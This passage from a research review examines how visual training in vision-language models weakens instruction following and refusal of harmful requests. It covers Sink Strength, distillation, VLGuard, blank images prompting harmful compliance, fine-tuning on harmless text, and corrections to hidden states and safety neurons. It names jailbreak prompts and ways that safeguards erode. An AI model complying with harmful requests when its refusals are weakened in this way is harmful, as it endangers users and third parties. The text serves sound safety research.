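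From this account, Choi and colleagues derive a measure called Sink Strength, the median value of $G$ over the heads and text positions in roughly the last ten layers of the language model. A developer can measure it before any visual training, using 15 prompts and, for a 7B model, about eight seconds on one graphics card. Sink Strengths of 2.36, 1.18 and 0.24 correspond to typical weights on the sink of 91%, 76% and 56%.

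| Vision-language model | Language model used for comparison | Sink Strength | Change on IFEval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| InternVL3.5 8B | Qwen3-8B | 2.36 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen3-8B | 2.36 | −5.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 1.44 | −7.9 |
| InternVL3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.18 | −8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.18 | −9.6 |
| Ovis2 8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.18 | −17.9 |
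| Molmo2-O 7B | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.24 | −18.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | −0.19 | −10.9 |
| Idefics3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −0.21 | −22.7 |

Qwen3 is the safest of these backbones by this measure, and Olmo-3, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are the most vulnerable. The measure had a strong rank correlation of 0.88 with the change on IFEval across all 17 vision-language models tested. However, 13 of the 17 have Qwen backbones, and several share the same one. The three models compared with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost between 8.9 and 17.9 points, so how a developer trains the model also matters a great deal.

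Sink Strength looks useful for choosing a backbone, but the evidence that a weakened sink causes the loss of instruction following is less convincing. In the 3B vision run, the IFEval score fell by 23 points during the first 1,000 steps, while Sink Strength rose from 0.41 to 0.54. Sink Strength later fell to 0.20 as IFEval partly recovered. If a weaker sink had caused the decline, the sink should have weakened first. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and argue that Sink Strength reflects a run's final state, not its step-to-step changes.

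Newer backbones differ from older ones in more than this normalisation. InternVL3.5 lost less than InternVL3, for example, but its developers also changed other parts of the training. Choi and colleagues tried adding the normalisation to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct just before visual training, and the model scored only 11 on IFEval at the first checkpoint. They conclude that the rest of the network has to develop alongside the normalisation during pretraining. The failure is weak evidence either way, because adding a new operation to a finished model may disrupt it for other reasons. A more direct test would be to switch off the normalisation in Qwen3 during visual training and check whether instruction following collapses.

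### Images, answer style or more training

Further training alone seems to explain little of the loss. The long-document version of Qwen2.5 kept its IFEval score, and the text-only Tülu run lost about 4 points by the end. In the small experiment by Shiono and colleagues, Llama 2-Chat's instruction following did not decline after training on text with format instructions.

Of the possible causes of weaker instruction following, the form of the training answers has the best-controlled evidence. Shiono and colleagues kept the photographs the same and changed only the format instructions and the answers, which changed how well the models followed instructions. Training on text without format instructions also made the models worse at following instructions. This agrees with *Sight Beyond Text*, where training without images gave nearly the same scores on text tests as training with them.

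It is harder to say how much of the loss was caused by images. The vision run lost 12 points more than the text-only run on the same backbone, but the two runs also used different data, so some of the 12 points could come from the many short answers in the LLaVA-1.5 mixture. Choi and colleagues also found that $W_q$ had moved about four times as far from the reference in Qwen2.5-VL as in the long-document model. Disruption of the backbone by images could explain this, but so could more training of Qwen2.5-VL.

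The comparison between photographs and descriptions isolates the effect of images better, because the questions and answers were identical. It suggests that images have a separate effect in Llama 2-Chat, but it used only 5,000 examples. Repeating the 3B vision run with a detailed description in place of every photograph would give a much better estimate of this effect. Based on the current evidence, answer style probably causes a substantial part of the loss, and images add an uncertain amount.

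### Restoring ability from the original language model

A developer who still has the original language model could try to mix its weights back into the vision-language model. Choi and colleagues tried seven merging methods on Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, and none restored Qwen2.5-VL's instruction following. The two mildest mixtures, one of which took 5% of its weights from the language model, did no serious further damage, but the stronger methods lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by tens of points.

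Distillation instead uses the original model as a teacher during training. Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LINGUDISTILL* on nanoVLM, a vision-language model with only 460 million parameters. The teacher was its language backbone, SmolLM-360M-Instruct, with frozen weights. The teacher had never learned to process images, so the researchers gave it access at each layer to the keys and values (the vectors used in attention) that the vision-language model had computed from the image and text. This gave the teacher some information about the picture when predicting the next word.

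In simplified form, the loss for each token of the answer is

$$\alpha\,\text{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)+(1-\alpha)\big(-\log p_S(y)\big).$$

The first term measures how far the vision-language model's predictions $p_S$ are from the teacher's predictions $p_T$, and the second is the ordinary loss on the correct token $y$. The researchers used a positive $\alpha$ for eight datasets that depend on language and general knowledge. They set $\alpha$ to zero for nine datasets of documents, charts and text in pictures, because the teacher is little help on these. They discarded the teacher after training, so the finished model is no larger or slower.

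| Model | Average on text-only tests | Average on documents and other vision-heavy tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original nanoVLM | 0.444 | 0.629 |
| After further visual training | 0.382 | 0.592 |
| With distillation on all data | 0.388 | 0.461 |
| With distillation on language-heavy data only | 0.444 | 0.557 |

Selective distillation brought the text-only average back to its earlier level. When Irawan and colleagues instead trained on the eight language-heavy datasets without a teacher, the average was 0.384, below that level. The earlier level was that of the original nanoVLM, which had already learned from images. The experiment therefore shows that distillation can undo the loss from a further round of visual training, but not that it fully restores the language model's ability before visual training.

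The text-only tests are ARC, which covers science questions, and HellaSwag, which covers common sense. Neither measures whether a reply follows a stated format, so the effect on instruction following is unknown. Each result comes from a single run of one very small model. Larger models may have less to recover on such tests, since knowledge scores barely fell in the study by Choi and colleagues.

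Even with selective distillation, the model did worse on visual tasks than it did after ordinary further training. Its score was 3.5% lower on DocVQA, a test of questions about documents, and 17.4% lower on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images. The model could still read printed words almost as well as before, but it had more trouble finding the right entry on a receipt or form and sometimes returned a neighbouring one. It also rounded numbers, shortened names and turned meaningless strings into real words, for example reading "PEAEC" as "peace".

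## Refusal of harmful requests before and after visual training

Most vision-language models that researchers have compared with their backbone language models refuse fewer harmful requests. Training a safety-tuned language model on harmless text can weaken its refusals about as much as visual training does, so images are not necessary for the decline.

### Hand-labelled answers from three pairs of models

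In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) tested whether visual instruction tuning makes a language model less safe. They compared LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat 7B. Each model received 40 questions, five on each of eight prohibited subjects such as fraud, illegal activities and violations of privacy. The vision-language models received every question twice, once with a plain white image and once with a relevant picture from LLaVA's training data. They also repeated the questions with adversarial text designed to make a chatbot drop its safeguards, for a total of 1,800 responses.

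The researchers labelled all the responses themselves as refusals, harmful, neutral or not applicable. A neutral response neither refuses nor does harm. For example, a model asked how to screen job candidates by race might describe measures against discrimination. Keyword matching would count that reply as compliance, so hand labelling is an advantage here. On a sample of 100 responses, the labellers' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.674, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they evidently disagreed about a fair number of borderline cases.

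All three vision-language models gave harmful answers more often than their backbones. On plain questions, LLaVA gave 6% more harmful answers than Vicuna, which would be two or three answers out of 40 if the figure is in percentage points. With the adversarial text, the gap was 27.5%. Because there were so few plain questions, the fact that all three pairs differed in the same direction is better evidence than the size of any one gap.

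The design does not separate the effect of visual training from the effect of having an image in the prompt. Pantazopoulos and colleagues used the white image to imitate a text-only request, but *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) notes that even blank images can lead a model to give harmful answers to requests it refuses in text. On plain questions, relevant pictures led to more harmful answers than white ones, so the image had some effect. Pantazopoulos and colleagues also pair Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat but describe Qwen-VL-Chat's training as starting from Qwen, so it may never have started from the chat version.

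### The same text without an image

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, gave identical text, without images, to three vision-language models and their language-model backbones. Two of the pairs were LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna v1.5, one at 7 billion parameters and the other at 13 billion. The third was MiniGPT-v2, which its developers trained with LoRA, and its backbone, Llama 2-Chat 7B.

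The tests were AdvBench (a set of 500 harmful instructions) and both halves of XSTest. The researchers detected refusals by keyword matching. "Language helpfulness" is the average of accuracy on MMLU (the broad knowledge test) and the share of replies that ChatGPT judged better than an older OpenAI model's.

| Model | AdvBench: complied | XSTest, unsafe: complied | XSTest, safe: answered | Language helpfulness |
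|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 3.3% | 9.5% | 74.0% | 55.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 6.5% | 26.5% | 91.2% | 49.0 |
| Vicuna v1.5 13B | 0.4% | 5.5% | 75.2% | 58.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2.1% | 10.0% | 85.2% | 54.0 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 68.4% | 41.2 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.0% | 16.5% | 88.8% | 40.1 |

In every pair, the vision-language model complied with more of the harmful requests than its underlying language model. The same was true on an adversarial version of AdvBench. No model received an image, so the changed weights must account for most of the increase, although the system prompt could also matter. Zong and colleagues used each model's default system prompt where it had one, and Llama 2-Chat's refusals on XSTest depend heavily on its system prompt.

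MiniGPT-v2's backbone, Llama 2-Chat, had much heavier safety training than Vicuna. The backbone refused every AdvBench instruction, but MiniGPT-v2 complied with 19% of them, a far higher rate than either LLaVA model. On the unsafe half of XSTest, it did better than the 7B LLaVA but worse than the 13B one. A strongly safety-trained backbone did not reliably produce a safer vision-language model, though the two designs and their training data differ too much to attribute the results to the backbone.

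The drop in language helpfulness is less certain than it looks. For the 7B pair, nearly all of the drop comes from the MMLU score, which fell from 48.6 to 36.5, while the judged quality of free-form replies fell by only one point. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same two models on MMLU in *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?* and found a rise from 45.5 to 48.9. The results probably differ because of details such as the prompt or how the chosen option was read. The first result alone is therefore not enough to show that visual training erased a quarter of the model's knowledge.

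### Refusing less of everything

The 7B LLaVA model complied with 17 percentage points more of the unsafe XSTest prompts than Vicuna did, but it also answered 17 points more of the safe ones. It may have become worse at recognising harmful requests, or it may recognise them as well as before but refuse less often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, can separate these two explanations. Zong and colleagues did not do the calculation below, but their table contains the figures it needs.

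Suppose that a model gives each request an internal score for how harmful it seems and refuses when the score is above some threshold. The scores of safe prompts form one bell curve and those of unsafe prompts another, with the same spread. Compliance with unsafe prompts rises if the curves move closer together or if the threshold moves up. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

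$$d'=z(H)-z(F).$$

Here $H$ is the share of unsafe prompts that the model refuses, $F$ is the share of safe prompts that it refuses, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that refused both kinds equally often would have a $d'$ of zero. The position of the threshold is

$$c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H)+z(F)\big),$$

where zero is halfway between the curves and a negative value means a leaning towards refusal.

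Vicuna 7B refused 90.5% of the unsafe prompts and 26% of the safe ones. LLaVA-1.5 7B refused 73.5% and 8.8%. This gives

$$d'_{\text{Vicuna}}=1.31-(-0.64)=1.95,\qquad d'_{\text{LLaVA}}=0.63-(-1.35)=1.98.$$

On this test, LLaVA's sensitivity, or ability to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, was about the same as Vicuna's. Its threshold was higher (0.36, compared with −0.33 for Vicuna), meaning that a prompt had to seem more harmful before LLaVA refused it. The same calculation gives less consistent results for the other models.

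| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Sensitivity $d'$ | Threshold $c$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 90.5% | 26.0% | 1.95 | −0.33 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 73.5% | 8.8% | 1.98 | 0.36 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, trained with LoRA | 69.0% | 12.0% | 1.67 | 0.34 |
| Vicuna v1.5 13B | 94.5% | 24.8% | 2.28 | −0.46 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 90.0% | 14.8% | 2.33 | −0.12 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 97.0% | 31.6% | 2.36 | −0.70 |
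| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.5% | 11.2% | 2.19 | 0.12 |

The threshold rose in every case. Sensitivity stayed level in the two fully trained LLaVA models and fell somewhat in the two models trained with LoRA, though those declines may be due to chance because XSTest is small. For the fully trained 7B pair, the 95% margin on the change in $d'$ is about ±0.4 if the two models' replies are treated as independent, so a moderate loss of sensitivity could have gone undetected.

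Keyword scoring is a more serious problem. If visual training changes the wording of a model's refusals, the keyword list will miss some refusals of both safe and unsafe prompts, which would look the same as a higher threshold for refusing. Zong and colleagues also used Llama-Guard as a judge. On that measure, the share of unsafe XSTest prompts that drew a harmful reply from the 7B model rose from 1.5% before visual training to 11.0% after it, so at least part of the change at that size is real. For the 13B model, the share stayed at 1.0%. The researchers trust the keyword scores more, because Llama-Guard had passed a fake product review as safe, but the 13B result is a reason to be cautious about the smaller rise that keyword scoring shows at that size.

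The calculation also relies on a single test whose safe prompts deliberately resemble unsafe ones. A shift in threshold could do little harm on ordinary requests, or a lot on harmful requests that are hard to recognise. However, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result in audio models, where training on harmless recordings suppressed refusals but preserved detection of harmful requests.

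### Harmful examples in the training data

Zong and colleagues found harmful examples in LLaVA's visual instruction data. The Llama-Guard classifier flagged 247 examples, or less than 0.04% of the training mixture, including sexual material, insults to religious groups, references to drug abuse and prompts written to get around safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because the classifier misses some harmful text. One likely source is the ShareGPT conversations, which Karamcheti and colleagues valued as the mixture's only safety data. If so, they contain examples of both refusal and harmful compliance.

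The researchers removed the flagged examples and trained LLaVA again. In the 7B model, compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 26.5% to 22.5%, reversing only 4 points of the 17-point rise over Vicuna. In the 13B model, it fell from 10.0% to 6.5%, close to Vicuna's 5.5%. Harmful examples may therefore explain a small part of the rise in the 7B model and most of it in the 13B model, at least on this test.

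Cleaning the data also made the 7B model more cautious with harmless requests. It answered 83% of the safe XSTest prompts, down from 91%, and by the calculation above its sensitivity was 1.71, no better than before. The clean data seems to have moved the threshold part of the way back. But each model was trained only once, so some of these differences could easily come from chance variation between runs. On AdvBench, the fall from 6.5% to 5.8% is about three prompts.

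LoRA changes fewer weights than full training, and in *Sight Beyond Text* it largely preserved the backbone's earlier answers on ethics. However, it preserved refusals less well than full training in the 7B LLaVA model, which complied with 10.6% of the AdvBench instructions after LoRA training and 6.5% after full training. With the cleaned data, the two rates were nearly equal, at 6.0% and 5.8%. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples, including harmful ones. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it directly by varying the number of harmful examples.

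### Repairing refusal with VLGuard

Since clean data was not enough, Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a dataset for training vision-language models to refuse harmful requests. Its training set has 2,000 images, about half of them harmful, and covers privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech. Each harmful image comes with one instruction and a reply that rejects it and explains why. Each safe image comes with two instructions, a harmless one with a helpful answer and a harmful one with a refusal. GPT-4V wrote all of the instructions and replies, about 3,000 pairs. A separate set of 1,000 images is used for testing.

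Developers can use the VLGuard data in two ways. In post-hoc fine-tuning, they train a finished model on VLGuard together with 5,000 examples from its original training data. In mixed fine-tuning, they add VLGuard to all of the original training data and repeat visual instruction tuning. VLGuard then makes up about 0.3% of LLaVA's training data.

| LLaVA-1.5 7B | XSTest, unsafe: complied | XSTest, safe: answered | Harmful request, safe image: complied | Harmful image: complied |
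|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 26.5% | 91.2% | 87.5% | 72.6% |
| Post-hoc fine-tuning | 6.0% | 80.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Mixed fine-tuning | 4.0% | 82.4% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

After either post-hoc or mixed fine-tuning, the model complied with fewer unsafe XSTest prompts than Vicuna and answered more of the safe ones. Calculated as before, $d'$ rose from 1.98 to 2.43 with post-hoc fine-tuning and 2.68 with mixed fine-tuning. The increase with mixed fine-tuning is unlikely to be due to chance. Lowering the refusal threshold alone would not have changed $d'$, so the model seems to have learned to distinguish safe from unsafe prompts better.

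The near-zero rates on VLGuard's own test are weaker evidence, because GPT-4V wrote the test in the same way as the training data. A model trained without any of the privacy examples still rejected all the harmful images in that category, which is more reassuring. The average on two visual question-answering tests rose slightly, from 61.4 to 62.8 in the post-hoc version. The title's claim of "almost no cost" therefore holds for task accuracy in these experiments. It is less accurate for over-refusal, because the repaired models refused 18 to 19% of the safe XSTest prompts, about twice as many as the original LLaVA.

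The ordinary examples were needed to keep over-refusal that low. When trained on VLGuard alone, the model rejected every unsafe XSTest prompt but answered only 42% of the safe ones. Its visual accuracy stayed the same, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the over-refusal. Adding 5,000 text-only examples from Alpaca worked about as well as adding 5,000 from LLaVA.

Text-only safety data was a poor substitute for VLGuard, because learning to refuse text requests did not carry over to most requests with an image. Zong and colleagues replaced VLGuard with the text-only safety data of Bianchi and colleagues and kept the 5,000 LLaVA examples. Compliance with AdvBench's harmful text requests fell from 6.5% to zero, but the model still complied with 85% of harmful requests about safe images, only slightly fewer than before.

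Whether a model refuses a harmful request can also depend on the form of output requested. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, gave five models harmful requests that called for either a written answer or a marked location in the image. On average, the models refused requests for a marked location 31 to 59 percentage points less often, depending on the subject.

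Zong and colleagues also ran the VLGuard test on ten existing vision-language models, and all complied with more than 60% of the harmful requests about safe images. mPLUG-Owl2, built on the base version of Llama 2, complied with 72%, while MiniGPT-v2, built on Llama 2-Chat, complied with 88%. The developers used different data and designs, so this does not show that building on a base model is safer. But these figures give little sign that the safety training of Llama 2-Chat still protected the finished model when it received images.

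### Harmless text has a similar effect

If visual training weakens refusal because it introduces images, training the same backbone on harmless text should weaken it less. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2-Chat 7B on two ordinary text datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and separately on LLaVA-Instruct with a CLIP image encoder attached. They made one pass through each dataset, with the same learning rate and batch size. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 5 for harm. The table gives the share of replies with the most harmful rating.

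| Training data | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alpaca (text) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (text) | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0.0% | 18.8% |

Training on text alone caused most of the drop in refusals that training with images did. The difference between Alpaca and LLaVA-Instruct is about nine replies out of 330, which could be due to chance. LLaVA-Instruct is also the larger dataset, so a single pass through it gave the model more training steps. Images may have their own effect on refusal, as they seemed to have on instruction following, but this experiment gives little reason to think the effect is large.

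Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as its weights change, or that training that rewards helpful answers may pull it away from refusing. The fall in both refusal rates on XSTest fits either explanation. Training settings also mattered. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the model more harmful after training on Alpaca, while more passes through the data did not necessarily do so. Two developers could therefore start from the same backbone and dataset and end up with quite different refusal rates.

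Training on some harmless datasets barely weakens a model's refusal of harmful requests. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train three instruction-tuned models on text about medicine, Python programming, science and the culture of Singapore. They then asked the models 5,000 harmful questions and used a judge model to classify each reply as safe or unsafe.

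| Training data | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4.4% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Singapore culture | 4.1% | 21.7% | 4.4% |
| Medicine | 15.3% | 41.2% | 11.1% |
| Medicine, answers reformatted | 4.5% | 37.7% | 6.3% |
| Science | 3.7% | 46.7% | 5.6% |
| Science, answers reformatted | 1.5% | 12.2% | 5.3% |

The reformatted rows come from an experiment in which a language model rewrote the answers as structured lists while keeping their content. This prevented nearly all of the damage that the medical data had done to Llama 3, and it left Mistral safer after science training than at the start. But reformatting the programming answers raised Qwen2's rate from 3.2% to 5.7%. The rewriting model had safety training, so it may also have changed the tone of the answers.

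The Singapore answers came from GPT-4 and often included phrases such as "as an AI". When Li and colleagues reformatted the answers to resemble the medical ones but kept these phrases, Llama 3 gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of the questions. When they removed the phrases as well, the rate rose to 39.3%. Mistral's rate also rose, but Qwen2's hardly changed. The reminders that it was an AI model seem to have helped Llama 3, at least, keep refusing harmful requests.

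These results suggest why LLaVA's training reduces refusals. Most of its visual examples have very short answers, without the structure or self-description that protected Llama 3. The ShareGPT conversations are the part of the mixture most likely to contain both. None of these studies tested this explanation in a vision-language model. One could test it by rewriting the visual answers as Li and colleagues rewrote the text ones and measuring refusals before and after.

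Harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses may be especially influential, because training on helpful answers to them directly reverses a refusal. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) investigates when this reversal spreads to harmful requests. Features shared by harmless and harmful requests could spread compliance from harmless requests to harmful ones, much as refusal triggers could spread refusal in the opposite direction.

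### Newer models

The LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 2 results are for models from 2023. Zhu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen2 models from 2024, using HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful requests.

| Language model | Harmful compliance | Vision-language model | Harmful compliance |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 24.6% | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 44.4% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 15.9% | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 34.1% |
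| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 15.9% | LLaVA-Video 7B | 36.0% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 15.9% | Qwen2-VL 7B | 11.4% |
| Qwen2 72B Instruct | 1.5% | Qwen2-VL 72B | 11.2% |

Compliance with harmful requests roughly doubled after visual training in the two LLaVA models built on Qwen2 7B Instruct, much as it did in LLaVA-1.5. Newer backbones and far more visual data did not prevent the increase. The LLaVA-OneVision figure is less certain, because the same model scored zero on a coding test where its backbone did well. It may have answered in an unusual format, which could also have affected its safety score.

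Qwen2-VL 7B is the exception, with a lower rate than its language model. With 200 requests, the difference of 4.5 points may be chance, but the rate clearly did not double as it did in the LLaVA models. Alibaba trained Qwen2-VL on more than 1.4 trillion tokens of images and text and released it as a finished chat model, so its training data may have included safety examples that the LLaVA mixtures lacked. That would not explain why the rate at 72B rose from 1.5% in the language model, the lowest in the table, to 11.2% in the vision-language version. Given that rise, size does not seem to protect a model either.

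Training on harmless text also weakens refusals in more recent language models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports substantially more harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B after one epoch of training on Dolly. The learning rate was 25 times the one Qi and colleagues used for Llama 2-Chat, but the training updated LoRA matrices instead of the full weights, so the sizes of the two effects are not comparable.

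## What internal measurements show about refusal when an image is present

A vision-language model may refuse a harmful request in text but comply when an image is attached. Its weights are the same in both cases, so researchers have looked for the cause by comparing the model's internal states with and without an image. In LLaVA-style models from 2023, the image changes these states in a way that seems to weaken refusal. In several newer models, an image has little effect or makes refusal more likely.

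### How an image can prevent a refusal

A language model represents each token at every layer as a vector called a hidden state. Most of these studies examine the last token's hidden state because it reflects the whole prompt and the model uses it to predict the first word of its reply.

The image vectors in the prompt change the last token's state even if the picture has nothing to do with the request. As a simplified example, suppose that a model refuses when its hidden state $h$ scores above a threshold $b$ along some direction $w$ that stands for harm. An image adds a shift $m$, and the score becomes

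$$w\cdot(h+m)=w\cdot h+w\cdot m.$$

If the text alone scores 2 and the threshold is 1, an image that contributes −1.5 lowers the score to 0.5 and the model complies, even though $w$ and $b$ haven't changed. Safety training on text needs to produce the right scores only for text, so it doesn't guarantee that $w\cdot m$ will be small.

### Measuring the shift in LLaVA

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024), Liu, Shang and colleagues from the University of California, Davis, and Amazon looked for such a shift in two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and in ShareGPT4V, a similar model. All three have Vicuna backbones. The researchers gave each model the same harmful requests in five forms: with a photograph, a blank image, a photograph covered in random noise, a caption in place of the photograph, and no image or caption.

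The main test set, VLSafe, has 1,110 harmful requests paired with harmless photographs. The harm is entirely in the text, and a model can answer without using the picture. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified each reply as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe replies, and the last column gives that share after a correction to the hidden states.

| Model | With photograph | With blank image | With caption | Request only | With photograph, corrected |
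|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 61.53% | 56.87% | 5.52% | 1.91% | 3.15% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 31.80% | 38.51% | 1.25% | 0.68% | 0.79% |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.09% | 52.36% | 5.32% | 4.13% | 1.46% |

A blank image raised the unsafe rate about as much as a real photograph did, while a caption raised it very little. The presence of image vectors mattered more than what the picture showed. The effect was smaller on a second set of 330 jailbreak prompts, which people had written to get around safeguards. The 7B model's unsafe rate on these prompts was 12.7% without an image and 21.5% with one.

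Liu and colleagues then reduced the hidden states from the top layer to two dimensions and plotted them. Inputs with and without an image formed separate clusters. This is only a correlation, and a fairly unsurprising one, since a model has to represent an image somehow. The researchers had to change the shift to find out whether it affects refusal.

### Correcting the shift while the model runs

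Their correction needs no further training. For a request $x$, the researchers record the hidden state with no image, $h(x)$, and with a meaningless image, $h(x,\text{img}')$. The difference estimates what the mere presence of an image does. They then remove this difference from the state that the model produces with the real image:

$$h^*(x,\text{img})=h(x,\text{img})+\alpha\big[h(x)-h(x,\text{img}')\big].$$

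With $\alpha=1$, this removes the whole estimated shift but should leave most of the information specific to the real picture. (The paper later writes the step with the opposite sign, probably by mistake, because its plots show the corrected states moving towards the text-only ones.)

The correction has two versions. The sample-level version, which produced the results in the table, computes a separate shift for each request. The dataset-level version finds the main direction of the shift across many examples and uses it for every request, which lowered the 7B model's unsafe rate to 5.41%. Both versions made that model take about a quarter longer to answer VLSafe requests.

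A direction computed from VLSafe alone also lowered the 7B model's unsafe rate on the jailbreak prompts, from 21.5% to 6.1%, so the correction was not specific to the VLSafe questions. Because the correction changed only the hidden states, this result is much better evidence that those states affect refusal than the plots are.

It is less clear that the correction restored Vicuna's original safeguard. The examples used to compute the shift were mostly harmful requests, and the model was about to refuse many of these without an image but comply with them when given a blank one. The difference between the two states may therefore include a general push towards refusing as well as the effect of having an image. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study in depth which examples are best for this purpose. Computing the shift from harmless requests alone would be a useful check, because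 the model should answer those with or without an image.

### The cost of the correction

General ability fell only slightly. With the sample-level correction, the 7B model's score on a set of open questions about images fell from 79.2 to 77.3, and its accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, fell from 68.0% to 66.1%. The 13B model's scores hardly changed.

Neither test measures over-refusal. Liu and colleagues report no results on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the correction may have made the models refuse many of those too. The unsafe rate also counts any safe reply as a success, even one that looks more like confusion than refusal. For example, when asked how to use skis to hurt people, LLaVA with the sample-level correction replied that it was sorry and wasn't sure what the user meant. After correction, ShareGPT4V was also safer with a photograph than on text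 alone, which is hard to explain if the method only undoes the effect of the image.

A test on the safe half of XSTest, with a blank image attached to each prompt, would help settle this. If the correction restores the text safeguard, the model should refuse about as many safe prompts as it does without an image. A much higher refusal rate would suggest that the correction only adds refusals.

### Whether harmful requests look safer

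A shift could move all requests closer to the safe side of a threshold, or it could make harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, found signs of both in LLaVA-1.5 7B and MiniGPT-4 7B. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from the hidden state whether a request was safe. The probe was right about 90% of the time on text-only versions of the requests, which had captions in place of the images, but a probe trained and tested on the versions with images was right only about 65% of the time.

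They also applied the text-trained probe to requests with images. It labelled about 95% of the safe requests and about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe. The researchers call this "safety perception distortion", but a probe's mistakes do not establish what the model itself uses to decide.

To measure the direction of the shift, they computed the average change $m$ from the captioned version to the image version, and the average difference $s$ from unsafe text to safe text. They compared the two using

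$$\cos(m,s)=\frac{m\cdot s}{\|m\|\,\|s\|},$$

which is higher when the image moves the state more directly towards the safe side. The value was higher for harmful requests that the model answered than for those it refused. This is again a correlation, and part of it may reflect the fact that a model about to comply has a different hidden state from one about to refuse.

Zou and colleagues remove only the part of the image's shift that points along $s$, which should do less harm to visual information. They report that this improved the safety of five models on two benchmarks without reducing general performance. Because $s$ comes from labelled safe and unsafe text, the method adds some safety information from outside the model. Adding a refusal pattern made even base models refuse most harmful requests, so a model that refuses after such a correction may not have had an intact safeguard beforehand.

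### Searching for shared safety neurons

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, studied ten newer models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Six have a vision encoder attached to an existing language model: Qwen2.5-VL 7B, three sizes of Qwen3-VL and two of InternVL3.5. The researchers classify the other four as natively multimodal: Gemma 4 31B, GLM-4.1V 9B Thinking, Qwen3.5 9B and its thinking variant.

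A neuron here is a single number inside a layer, and a safety neuron is one that helps cause refusals of harmful input. Li and colleagues first compared harmful requests a model refused with safe ones it answered, and used linear probes to shortlist about 2,000 neurons whose values differed between the two groups. They then temporarily altered each of the leading candidates. A candidate counted as a safety neuron only if altering it made the model less likely to begin a refusal, and the effect was larger than chance alone could explain, based on 300 control neurons. They repeated the search because other neurons can take over when the first ones stop working.

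The shortlist is based on correlation, while the second test uses intervention. For the visual search, the researchers paired every picture, harmful or safe, with the same neutral request for the steps of the activity shown, so any difference between the two groups had to come from the pictures.

They found 48 to 130 safety neurons per model with text, or about 0.01% of all neurons, but only 0 to 9 with images. They don't report the percentage overlap between the two sets, which would mean little with so few visual neurons. Instead, they judge whether text and images share safety neurons by the effects of interfering with each set. Interfering with the text neurons lowered refusal of direct harmful requests by an average of 43 percentage points, and lowered refusal by 20 points when the request was neutral and only the picture was harmful. Interfering with the visual neurons had almost no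 effect on refusal of direct requests. With harmful pictures, it raised refusal in some models and lowered it in others.

These models therefore seem to rely partly on the same neurons to refuse harmful pictures as they do to refuse harmful text. In Qwen3.5 9B, interfering with those neurons mostly removed the usual wording of a refusal, but a judge still counted many of the replies as refusals. In Qwen3-VL 2B, the interference changed whether the model refused.

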